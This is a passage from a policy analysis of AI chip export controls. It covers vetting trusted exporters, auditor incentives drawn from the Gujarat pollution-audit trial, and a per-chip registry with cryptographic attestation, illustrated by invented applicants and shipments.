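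Officials should also talk to people outside the compliance department. Carlson and Huneke, in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, advise auditors to look at data from across a company, not only what the people under audit hand over. They note that American law generally treats a company as knowing whatever its employees collectively know. The compliance officer may not know, for example, that a support engineer keeps getting calls in Mandarin about servers registered in Johor.

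### Who owns the customer

Customer due diligence usually starts with a form on which the buyer gives its name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and financial statements. The exporter may compare some of this with a company register. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) points out that this kind of check has limited value because it relies on what the buyer reports about itself.

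For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect much more: every parent company and beneficial owner (a person who ultimately owns or controls the business), the size of each stake, the names of directors and senior executives, the intended use, and the address of each site that will hold the chips. The exporter would then check the names against US government blacklists. The most important for chips is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden links to listed firms, but it misses links that are not in its data.

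The law on ownership is currently unsettled. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, as BIS (2025) summarises it, automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed firm held 30 percent of a data centre company and another held 25 percent, the company would face the same restrictions as its owners. According to International Trade Insights (2025), the rule also required an exporter to get a licence if it knew of a listed owner but could not determine that owner's share.

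BIS suspended the rule after six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. A trusted-trade regime could require its members to apply the 50 percent test anyway. This would show real commitment, since members would give up sales that their competitors can still make. The test would not catch a smuggler who keeps the listed firm's share at 49 percent or registers the shares in a relative's name.

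*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) describes how smugglers get past even careful checks. They may buy a "shelf" company, registered years ago and left dormant so that it would look established. They may also run ordinary business through a front company to create a normal trading history, and forge accounts good enough to pass standard document checks. Once a seller becomes suspicious, the smugglers close the company and open another.

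A good applicant would therefore compare what the customer claims with facts that are harder to fake, such as its electricity contract, its paying clients and the source of its money. This comparison would have shown that Megaspeed had far too little cash for the chips it went on to buy. The applicant would also repeat the check whenever a customer changes owners, and study its own sales over time. Carlson and Huneke suggest looking for new customers that "picked up the slack" after sanctions or export controls cut off old ones.

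### Distributors and resellers

An exporter that sells through distributors and resellers may know its own customers well without knowing who ends up with the chips. To qualify, it would need contracts that require these firms to make the same ownership checks, name the final buyer before delivery, and impose the same terms on anyone they sell to.

A chip designer's authorised network can be fairly small. In Japan, where Nvidia has its largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region, Harithas counted five official distributors, three authorised server builders and ten authorised resellers. The greater risk is further down the supply chain. Authorised sellers sometimes buy more than they need, to get a bulk discount or guard against shortages, and sell the surplus to smaller firms that lack the staff and software for serious checks. Harithas thought this unlikely for the scarcest chips,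 such as the H100, but more plausible for weaker data-centre chips and powerful gaming chips. Sellers would have much less reason to resell their surplus if the designer bought back unsold stock.

Contract terms mean little if nobody enforces them. In a 2024 investigation of American technology in Russia's war against Ukraine, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee criticised semiconductor companies for auditing their distributors too little and urged them to audit every one annually. Carlson and Huneke worry that this would increase the number of audits without improving them. They cite an audit official at one company who told the investigators that distributor audits were "not difficult" and "scripted". If a few bad actors handle most of the diversion, as they assume, running the same easy audit on every distributor will hardly reduce it. An applicant should be able to show that it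 audits its riskiest resellers hardest and has dropped some of them.

### Shipment records

Avellar and Grunewald would test an applicant's records by tracing a random sample of chips through the paperwork. The reviewer would first check whether the parties, quantities and destinations on the licence match those on the purchase order, invoice and export filing. The reviewer would then check whether the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving log at the buyer's warehouse.

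The auditor, not the exporter, should choose which serial numbers to check and get the tracking data directly from the carrier. Otherwise the exporter can submit records only for the chips it can account for. Avellar and Grunewald propose using software to compare the exporter's customer checks with its licences and shipments, which would reveal any large buyer that the exporter never checked.

They still consider document checks weak on their own, and would use them only for direct sales because it is hard to hold a seller liable after a resale. The checks would therefore cover only a small part of an exporter's trade if it sells mostly through resellers.

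### Past violations and consent to audit

A clean record is weak evidence that an exporter is reliable if most diversion goes undetected. Suppose that 10 of 100 exporters have had chips diverted to China, and that investigators discover a quarter of such cases, the central guess in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Two or three of the ten will have a violation on file. Among the 97 or 98 exporters with clean records, seven or eight will have had chips diverted without anyone noticing. A clean record therefore lowers the probability that an exporter has had chips diverted only from 10 percent to just under 8 percent.

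Officials can learn more from voluntary disclosures. An exporter that found a diverted server, reported it and closed the account has shown that its checks work. If BIS counted that report against the exporter, applicants would learn not to look for diversion. But firms can game disclosures by reporting many clerical errors while hiding a problem with a large customer. Officials should ask how the firm discovered each problem and what it changed afterwards.

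Consent to audit is the easiest of the six to promise. An exporter can open its own offices to inspectors, but the chips are usually in a building that belongs to someone else. Its sales contracts would have to give inspectors access to the customer's site at short notice and let the exporter stop further deliveries if the customer refuses. Local law may also obstruct inspections. Carlson and Huneke warn that China has made it difficult for its citizens to help enforce other countries' rules, even when they work abroad. The best test of an applicant's consent is an unannounced visit to one of its customers before admission.

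### Approved sellers and digital waybills

In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Harithas proposes moving from blacklisting bad companies to approving good ones. To earn a certificate, distributors, resellers and logistics firms would attend a workshop on the export rules and common smuggling tactics and pass a test. They would return for a refresher at least once a year, and could lose the certificate if an audit or spot check found they had neglected to check their customers.

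Each sale would have a digital waybill, an electronic shipping document with a scannable code. It would list the chips' quantity, value, origin and destination, and have space for customs officers to sign at each checkpoint. The buyer would have to choose an approved logistics firm at the point of sale, or the seller would cancel the order. Approval would depend on criteria including a five-year record of incidents and violations, background checks on staff, financial audits and the directness of the firm's routes. Each month, logistics firms would report to BIS any consignment that had not arrived within a set period of two to four weeks.

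The plan focuses on the early part of a chip's journey because chips are easy to hide later. Harithas estimates that one small freight box can hold 609 H100s, worth about $24 million at his assumed price of $40,000 each. His plan would quickly expose a seller whose recorded sales did not match its shipments.

It would do much less about a buyer that takes delivery as promised and moves the chips a month later. It would also not have exposed Megaspeed, whose chips went missing after they reached Nvidia's customer. The workshop tests whether a reseller knows the rules, which a smuggler also has good reason to learn.

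Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* describes the incentives Harithas proposes. Distributors and resellers would receive a share of the fee on every waybill, and logistics firms that submit to BIS audits could get faster customs treatment after their first year. He also thinks insurers might charge less for shipments that are easier to trace. The fee share is the weakest of these incentives because it rewards resellers for issuing waybills whether or not they are accurate. The money would be better spent on checking the waybills.

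### Easier licensing for more secure chips

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington research group, would judge the product instead of the seller. His *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, builds on an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule that allowed a foreign firm to receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He would cut that limit to about 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had a new "High Security" certificate.

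To get approval, the exporter would have to convince BIS that the chip has at least one of two features. The first lets the exporter and BIS check regularly, for example monthly, that the chip has not moved to a forbidden destination. The second sharply reduces the chip's usefulness for prohibited work such as training certain AI models, especially if someone moves the chip. Either feature would also have to resist tampering or make it evident. The exporter would bear the burden of proof and could meet it by paying independent experts to attack the chip. One approval would cover all identical chips, and BIS could revoke it if the protection failed.

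Burga's scheme tightens the limit for ordinary chips and keeps the old limit for certified ones, so even a useless certificate would leave the controls no looser than before. BIS set a precedent in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The large American cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard.

A smuggler could get around the limit of 200 by buying through several shell companies. Burga himself notes that one can be set up online for a few thousand dollars. Nine could together buy 1,700 uncertified chips, which he values at $42.5 million, so the extra companies might add a tenth of one percent to the cost. The smuggler would also have to get all nine past the suppliers' checks, and the quality of those checks matters more than the limit.

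The scheme also needs a new legal basis. The November 2026 repeal removed several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster, so the exemption that Burga wanted to amend has probably gone. BIS could still use his idea for Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries that came under licensing that month. But a certificate alone gives no information about the firm that sells the chip, so a careless reseller would get the same benefit as a careful one from the same Nvidia product.

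### Auditors for hire

BIS doesn't have enough people to verify all this evidence itself. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private, for-profit auditors. Companies importing certain goods would have to hire one. The auditor would submit a plan for BIS to approve, make random site visits, and report any sign of diversion. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and even manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

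BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or let exporters ship without a licence if the buyer has an approved auditor. The second option is close to trusted trade. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three staff for two to five months to set up the programme and 6 to 14 staff to run it.

One estimate is that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. With 840 inspections a year, that is just under $3,000 per visit, which seems low if auditors have to fly in but reasonable if they work from a local office.

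The 95 percent figure assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often, so they would be less likely to catch smuggling at small ones. If the chance of a visit were proportional to the number of chips, a site with 10,000 of the million chips would have a 98 percent chance of at least one visit in six months, while a site with 100 chips would have a 4 percent chance. Focusing on large sites is a sensible use of inspectors if large front companies do most of the smuggling, but small sites would need some other check.

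A harder problem is that the importer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that reports missing chips may lose that client and frighten off others, while one known to be lenient will attract business. Many official schemes accept this arrangement. The Australian Department of Agriculture, which approves auditors for food and farm exporters, bars them from auditing a firm that employs them directly, but states that payment by the audited firm "does not constitute a conflict of interest".

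### The Gujarat trial

A large field experiment in India gives strong reason to doubt this. Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when someone other than the factory chose and paid the auditor.

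Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that a designer of chip audits might suggest. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

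The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
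- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory as meeting the pollution standard, and a suspicious number were just below the limit. The new system cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives, and not just better auditors, explain the improvement. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

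Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better audits, and repeat checks would do less if factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

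Auditing chips is harder than auditing factories in at least two ways. Servers, unlike a factory's chimney, can be moved between the audit and the repeat visit. The bribes could also be much larger, because a single eight-chip server can be worth more than $300,000, about a hundred times the cost of an inspection under Aarne and Grunewald's estimate. Prosecutors in the 2026 Super Micro indictment allege that defendants prepared dummy servers with false serial-number labels for inspectors to find. People willing to do that would probably also try to bribe an auditor.

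Even so, the trial suggests changing the proposal so that BIS assigns the auditors, pays them from a fund financed by a fixed fee per chip, and has someone else repeat a fifth of their visits without notice. That would mean 168 repeat visits a year for every million chips. If these cost as much as the original visits, the total would rise from $2.50 to $3 per chip. BIS should also bar manufacturers from auditing their own customers. The same rules should apply to auditors who review exporters' applications, since exporters can seek out lenient auditors as easily as importers can.

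### What to grant at each tier

C-TPAT gives trusted traders more benefits as they provide more evidence, and a chip programme could do the same. One possible version would have three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Officials have reviewed the application and traced a sample of shipments | A licence decision within 30 days |
| Audited | An assigned auditor has checked the exporter and visited customers' sites | One licence for several named customers, valid for two years |
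| Continuous | The exporter also provides regular proof of where each chip is | No licence for shipments to approved customers, with a report after each delivery |

The entry tier should offer only faster review. Officials would still examine every order, so admitting a bad exporter by mistake would do limited harm. At the top tier, officials would no longer see individual orders in advance and would have to rely on evidence from after delivery instead.

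The benefits would matter most for sales to foreign-owned buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, because exporters already need no licence to supply most American-owned buyers there. An exporter whose foreign customers are mainly subsidiaries of American cloud companies would therefore gain almost nothing from joining, unless BIS made the existing exemption depend on the same evidence.

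### Small exporters and impostors

Much of the cost of qualifying is fixed. A firm needs someone who understands the rules, a subscription to ownership data and time to prepare for audits, whether it sells 500 or 500,000 chips a year. Harithas argues against excluding small resellers altogether, because many break the rules through ignorance or lack of staff. He would offer them recorded training and technical help with the waybill system. BIS could also pay for a shared ownership-screening service. Charging a fee per chip would help small exporters too. At $3 a chip, an exporter responsible for 500 chips would pay $1,500 a year, about half the cost of one visit, and larger firms would cover the rest.

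Officials should hold small firms to the same standard of evidence as large ones. If exporters below a certain size could qualify without an audit, smugglers would set up firms just below that size.

Trusted status is also valuable to smugglers, because officials look less closely at the firms that hold it. A smuggler might buy an approved exporter, bribe one of its employees or, most simply, become its customer. Megaspeed's certificate as an Nvidia cloud provider, for example, must have made it look safer to other suppliers.

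BIS could make verified-exporter status harder to exploit by suspending it automatically when a firm changes hands, limiting the number of chips a new member can ship in its first year, and continuing random checks at every tier. It could also look for members whose sales jump soon after admission. Some will have won business through faster delivery, as the programme intends, but BIS should still visit their new customers.

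### Two applicants compared

Two invented applicants show how officials might combine the evidence. The first is a chip designer that exports 400,000 chips a year, selling 160,000 directly to a few large cloud companies and 240,000 through five distributors and about 200 resellers. The second builds servers containing 4,000 chips a year and sells them directly to six customers. Officials score each kind of evidence from 0 to 4.

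| Evidence | Chip designer | Server builder |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance programme | 4: large, experienced team that has refused orders | 2: one capable officer with no deputy |
| Customer due diligence | 2: thorough for direct buyers; relies on resellers' word for the rest | 4: has identified the owners of all six customers and visited each |
| Duties on resellers | 1: contracts bind distributors but not the resellers below them | 4: uses no resellers; contracts forbid resale without consent |
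| Shipment records | 2: auditor traces 140 of 200 sampled chips | 4: auditor traces 196 of 200 |
| Past record | 3: two serious disclosures, with the causes fixed | 2: no violations, but only three years of trading |
| Consent to audit | 2: covers its own offices and its distributors | 4: covers every customer's site |
| **Total out of 24** | **14** | **20** |

If the samples are representative, the designer can't account for about 120,000 of the chips it exports in a year, compared with about 80 for the builder. Most of those 120,000 chips may be where they should be, but the designer has no way to show it. An official who judged by reputation or the size of the compliance department would still choose the designer.

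Adding up the scores can also mislead. The designer could reach 18 points with a few improvements to its offices and paperwork, without learning anything about its resellers. BIS should therefore set a minimum for each kind of evidence, so that an excellent training programme can't make up for an unknown buyer.

It could also judge each sales route separately. Suppose the auditor traced all 80 sampled chips that the designer sold directly, but only 60 of the 120 sold through resellers. The direct sales might then qualify for the audited tier at once, while the reseller sales stayed under ordinary licensing. The designer would have a reason to fix its contracts, and its large cloud customers would not have to wait for it to do so.

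The builder's high score depends on one compliance officer and six customers, so a single resignation or takeover could undo it. If a newly registered company bought the largest customer and tripled its order, officials would need to check the new owner before the next shipment, however good the builder's record.

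## Keeping one record for each chip from factory to disposal

In the comparison of two applicants, the auditor lost track of 60 of the designer's 200 sampled chips. All 60 had been sold through resellers. Conklin's remedy is end-to-end lifecycle tracking, which would give every chip one record, opened at the factory, updated each time the chip changes hands and closed only when it is destroyed. A chip registry is the database of these records. A chip's chain of custody is the unbroken history of who held it, where and when.

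*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that governments keep of nuclear material, and rates it feasible in the near term. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, so a registry would have few starting points, though the chips then spread out through hundreds of firms.

### What the record contains

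A useful record needs at least six entries:

- **Chip identity:** a number that the chip can prove is its own.
- **Parent server:** the machine that holds the chip.
- **Owner:** the company that has legal title to it.
- **Approved site:** the address where it should be.
- **Authorisation:** the licence or exemption that lets this owner have it there.
- **Last verified date:** the last day on which the chip itself proved its identity.

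The last entry matters most because the other five are declarations, which can stay unchanged for years after someone has smuggled the chip to Shenzhen. The record should also include a log of every past change to the six entries, which users can add to but not edit.

The record has to follow the chip and not just the server, because technicians move chips between servers. The table shows what each stage would add to the record.

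| Stage | Event recorded | Who signs | What software can confirm | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chips on each finished wafer | Chip factory | Totals agree with wafer records | How many wafers the factory ran |
| Packaging and test | Parts joined in one package; pass or fail | Packaging firm and chip designer | The chip holds the right secret key | Destruction of failed chips |
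| Board assembly | Chips mounted on each board | Board maker | Every chip answers when the board has power | Fate of scrapped boards |
| Server integration | Board fitted in a server | Server builder | Which chips answer through which server | The label on the case |
| Distribution | Sale to a new owner | Seller and buyer | Buyer matches the authorisation; quantities add up | Who controls the buyer |
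| Transit | Dispatch, handovers and arrival | Carrier and recipient | Route of the shipment tracker | Contents of the crate |
| Installation | First start at the approved site | Data centre | Identity and rough location | Exact building |
| Operation | Regular checks | Chip, automatically | Identity and rough location on that date | Who uses the chip, and for what |
| Repair | One chip out, another in | Data centre and repair firm | Identity of the new chip | Whereabouts of the dead one |
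| Resale | New owner and site | Both owners, and BIS if a licence is necessary | Chips answer from the new site | The buyer's plans |
| Disposal | Destruction | Recycler and a witness | The chip no longer answers | That it no longer exists |

Many AI chips combine several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, so the registry has to link each die to the finished product. The industry standard SEMI E142 already does this by recording where each die sat on the wafer and where it went in the package. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, packaging companies put off adopting it because their profit margins are thin, but some now lose business without it.

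Rejected chips can go missing as early as the testing stage. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that customers of a previous employer had returned faulty devices that turned out to be the company's own rejects, which somebody had picked up after testing and sold. An AI chip that fails its test may still have most of its computing power, so the registry should open a record before the final test and, if the chip fails, keep the record open until someone accounts for the chip. If records began only with chips that passed, a chip labelled as failed could leave the factory without a record.

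During distribution, software can at least flag mismatched totals, such as a reseller that has bought 1,000 chips but registered sales of 1,100. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip. It would also have auditors check the register at random, because training a leading AI model takes so many chips that a sample should reveal that they are missing.

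Under that rule, a seller would want the buyer to sign quickly, because the signature transfers responsibility for the chips. Both parties should have to sign, or a seller could assign its missing chips to a company that had never heard of them. But the rule deters only holders that have something to lose and that officials can still find a year later, and few shell companies meet both conditions.

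### Tying the record to the silicon

A serial-number label is a poor link between a chip and its record because anyone who has seen the number can print it on another label. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly carried such labels.

A device certificate works differently. It is a small digital file in which the manufacturer vouches for one chip, and it relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip stores the secret key internally and never reveals it. Anyone may have the public key. A check has five steps:

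1. During production, the manufacturer gives the chip its secret key, or the chip generates one.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the matching public key to the chip's serial number and model.
3. Later, a checking computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result with its certificate.
5. The checking computer uses the manufacturer's public key to test the certificate, and the chip's public key to test the signature.

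The signed reply is called an attestation. An impostor can't pass the check by replaying an old reply, because each check uses a new number, or by copying the certificate, because the copy doesn't include the secret key. The electronics industry has standards for this. IEEE 802.1AR specifies how a device carries its identity, and DICE derives a device's keys partly from the software it starts up with, so tampering with that software changes the keys.

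Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors quickly screen chips by serial number, then confirm the result by requesting an attestation from a powered-on chip. The attestation step would expose a dummy server with no working chip inside.

Using a secret key to check a chip's identity would not defeat every fraud. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard theft of the key as the main security problem, since a thief could use it to answer for the chip from anywhere. A smuggler might not need to steal the key. A dummy server in Johor could pass the inspector's random number over the internet to the real chip in China and send back its valid reply. Timing the reply can expose this trick if the detour is long enough. A certificate also contains no information about ownership, so if a distributor registers the wrong buyer, checking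 the chip's identity will not reveal the error.

Chips already in use are another gap in the record. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that an evader could combine new, tracked chips with older, unregistered ones, and that software for training AI across mixed hardware is making this easier. *OHGOOD: A Coordination Body for Compute Governance* argues that poor identifiers on existing chips are no reason to delay tracking them, since tracking would still have some value in the meantime. An export programme could enrol older chips when they next come in for repair or change hands, and record whether each entry relies on an attestation or a label.

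### Chips that are switched off

A chip needs power to produce a digital signature. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot answer a server's requests, so remote checks would miss any diversion between export and installation. In the weeks between, the record depends on waybills, seals and shipment trackers.

If the recipient is careful and honest, a numbered seal can show that someone opened a crate, but not what was in it when the sender closed it. A tracker reports only its own position, so a thief who finds it can leave it in the warehouse or move it to a crate of other goods. These measures are still worth using for expensive shipments because they force a smuggler to involve more people, such as the carrier's driver or the warehouse clerk.

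Many chips could be out of contact at once. If the invented designer's 400,000 exported chips a year each spent six weeks between the final factory test and their first start in a data centre, about 46,000 would be out of contact at any moment.

To improve the records of this stage, the State Department offered up to $50 million in 2026 for a "Silicon Highway", a system to track AI hardware and critical minerals through friendly countries. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) calls for a cryptographically signed log of each product's journey from the freight facility to the destination port. Software would also compare x-ray images and photographs with the declared goods. Shippers that pass could join a registry and use a customs "Fast Lane".

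The project starts with a pilot in Panama, and PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* reports that the department would expand it if the pilot goes well. The $50 million has to cover both phases, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026). Applicants must disclose any shipping or customs business they own, since the platform might rate its own operator's cargo.

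The Fast Lane is a more concrete reward than anything in Conklin's essay. But the signed log stops at the port, before most known diversion begins. Panama is also far from the routes between Taiwan and Southeast Asia, so the pilot may provide little information about the shipments that worry BIS most.

A registry can limit the silent period without new hardware by setting a deadline for the first start. If a chip left the factory on 4 January and the deadline was 60 days, its record would become overdue on 5 March unless the chip had proved its identity from the approved site. The owner would then have to explain the delay or show the crate to an inspector. Data centres also keep spare chips on shelves, sometimes for years. Staff could plug each spare into a test machine every few months, which would be inconvenient but would make it harder to claim that a missing chip was in storage.

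### Who should keep the registry

Most registry proposals come from people with larger aims than export control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would let governments halt dangerous AI training worldwide. An international body would keep a registry of what chip factories produce and sell, and a database of every finished chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use. Inspectors would compare both with factory logs and customs papers. Scher and Thiergart, who also have treaties in mind, would prioritise tracking chips over looking for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many sites, and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

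*Report: Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* proposes a more modest plan, in which Congress would direct and fund BIS to register high-end chips. Avellar and Grunewald also favour a registry at BIS. The registry would let officials compare reports from different firms and pick serial numbers at random for checks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that to cover re-exports, BIS would need cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which it may not get everywhere.

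The alternatives are to leave the records with each manufacturer or to keep them in a shared ledger, a database of which many firms hold identical copies. Firms can add entries to the ledger but cannot change existing ones without the others noticing.

| Keeper | Accuracy | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Can compare all manufacturers and licences; depends on foreign firms' reports | One agency holds everyone's sales data | New staff and systems at an agency short of both |
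| Each manufacturer | Best data on identity and repairs; weak on resale | Customers' data stay with their supplier | Low for large firms, which have much of the data already |
| Shared ledger | Past entries are hard to change; false entries are as easy as ever | Rivals may learn from each other's trades unless encryption hides them | Every firm must join and adapt its software |

A shared ledger solves the least pressing of these problems. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a blockchain, the kind of ledger behind Bitcoin, to track serial numbers across borders. That would stop a distributor from changing the record of a past sale, but not from entering false information at the time of the sale. Persuading firms to join is also difficult. IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched a blockchain platform for cargo documents in 2018, and announced its closure four years later because too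 few others in the industry had committed to it.

Manufacturers are better placed to keep the record because they issue the certificates, handle the repairs and already know the first buyer. But the knowledge standard gives them little reason to look for diverted chips. A buyer could also mix chips from Nvidia, AMD and others in one building, so no single manufacturer would know about all the chips there.

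A central registry shows trade secrets to fewer companies but stores them all in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists an international chip registry among the measures that could reveal information companies have a legitimate interest in keeping private. A record of every chip's address would show which AI company is about to expand, and by how much.

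It would probably be best to split the record between manufacturers and BIS. Manufacturers would keep the certificates, repair histories and technical data. BIS would keep only the six entries and the log of changes, which is enough to check that every chip a factory made is with an owner, in transit or scrapped. Storage would cost very little. With 20 events per chip and a kilobyte for each event, a million chips would need 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Dealing with mistakes would cost much more. If clerks recorded one event in a thousand incorrectly, there would be 20,000 errors, and someone would have to distinguish them from signs of smuggling.

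### Controlling who uses the product

Some proposals would track how a product is used as well as where it is. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*, by William Reinsch and Emily Benson (2021), examines a system that would restrict an exported machine to verified users and monitor what they did with it. The manufacturer would build in a security chip and connect it to software that updates over the internet. Users would log in by face, voice or thumbprint. The system would compare the machine's activity with the conditions of its export licence, and someone could switch the machine off remotely.

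BIS used to run a paper version of this idea, licensing some machine tools on the condition that the foreign buyer print a record of what the machine was doing and send it in. Officials interviewed for the report doubted that they could handle a digital version. One former official asked how an enforcement agent would know "what all these 1s and 0s mean". Most interviewees wanted the manufacturer to receive and analyse the data and report anything odd, while the government decided what to do about it. They expected customers to object, and noted that European buyers typically insist that suppliers disable such technology.

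Microsoft paid for the report and uses a version of the technology in its Xbox consoles, so it had an interest in the conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks. But the report also concludes that the system would suit only a small number of products, such as machine tools and telephone base stations, and would not be useful for finished semiconductors because manufacturers could not embed it in microprocessors.

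That last objection has weakened, since advanced AI chips now contain their own keys and can attest to their identity. The login is harder to apply to chips, because thousands of people in other countries may use a data centre through cloud accounts, whereas a machine tool has one operator standing at it. A thumbprint scanner at the data centre's door would identify only the technicians.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a stricter version for AI chips. Each chip would hold a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, and would slow down or stop if the licence expired. The paper says this may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because criminals or governments could abuse the off switch. A registry is much less intrusive because it records who has each chip and where it is, and leaves it to other checks to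 cover how the chip is used.

Reinsch and Benson thought the government would most likely recommend but not require the technology, and count its use in favour of a licence application. This resembles trusted trade, except that the exporter would get better odds of approval but no promise of a faster decision.

### What prescription drugs show about the timetable

The United States has already built one national system for tracking individual items. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of November 2013 requires every package of most prescription drugs to carry a square barcode containing its serial number, product code, batch and expiry date. Under the ten-year schedule Congress set, firms would start passing on paperwork about whole batches in 2015, manufacturers would add serial numbers by November 2017, and every sale between firms would come with an electronic record of the individual packages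 by November 2023.

Phasing in the drug-tracing rules took thirteen years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held off enforcing the serial-number rule for a year because manufacturers weren't ready. It also postponed the last stage by a year, then gave firms that were still connecting their systems more time: manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August, larger pharmacies until November, and small pharmacies until November 2026. Getting thousands of companies to exchange data in the same format was harder than printing the numbers. A wholesaler that received a pallet without its data file had to decide whether to quarantine good medicine.

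Each firm keeps its own records for six years and must be able to tell investigators, usually within a day or two, where it bought a package and to whom it sold it. There is no central database, so officials reconstruct a package's history by going from one firm to the next. The records stop at the pharmacy, and no one can look up where a particular package is today.

Serial numbers are still useful because a pharmacist with a suspicious bottle can ask the manufacturer whether the number is real, and a wholesaler can check a returned package before selling it again. In a lawsuit that became public in 2022, the drug company Gilead accused distributors of selling tens of thousands of bottles of its HIV medicines with forged purchase histories. Some were genuine Gilead bottles with other pills inside. Electronic records from each real seller make purchase histories harder to forge, but a serial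 number on a bottle doesn't show which pills are inside.

A chip registry could be quicker to build than a drug-tracking system because it would cover far fewer items, from a handful of designers, and the best chips already have a built-in identity. Drug tracking mainly has to keep fakes out of the supply chain, and every honest buyer who scans a package helps. The registry would have the harder job of detecting when genuine chips are diverted, and the last person to scan them may be the smuggler. Only routine checks that chips are still where they should be will reveal that some are missing. The drug law has no equivalent of the registry's last verified date.

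### Following 1,024 chips

An invented order shows how the record would work. A builder in Taiwan assembles 128 servers with eight chips each, 1,024 in all. It sells them to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. One BIS licence, Licence A, names both buyers. From when the servers start running, the registry checks each chip every Monday. In the first year, technicians replace five failed chips. The data centre then sells 16 servers to a company in Penang under Licence B.

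| Event | Chips | Parent server | Owner | Approved site | Authorisation | Last verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027: builder tests the servers | 1,024 | 1–128 | Builder | Factory, Taiwan | Assembly only | 4 January 2027 |
| 11 January: distributor buys them | 1,024 | 1–128 | Distributor | Warehouse, Singapore | Licence A | 4 January 2027 |
| 3 February: data centre buys them | 1,024 | 1–128 | Data centre | Johor | Licence A | 4 January 2027 |
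| 15 February: servers start up | 1,024 | 1–128 | Data centre | Johor | Licence A | 15 February 2027 |
| 14 February 2028: five chips replaced so far | 1,024 (1,019 original, 5 new) | 1–128 | Data centre | Johor | Licence A | 14 February 2028 |
| | 5 failed | None | Chip designer | Repair depot, Singapore | Return for repair | Last reply before each failed |
| 6 March 2028: data centre sells 16 servers | 896 | 1–112 | Data centre | Johor | Licence A | 6 March 2028 |
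| | 128 | 113–128 | Penang company | Penang | Licence B | 6 March 2028, in Johor |
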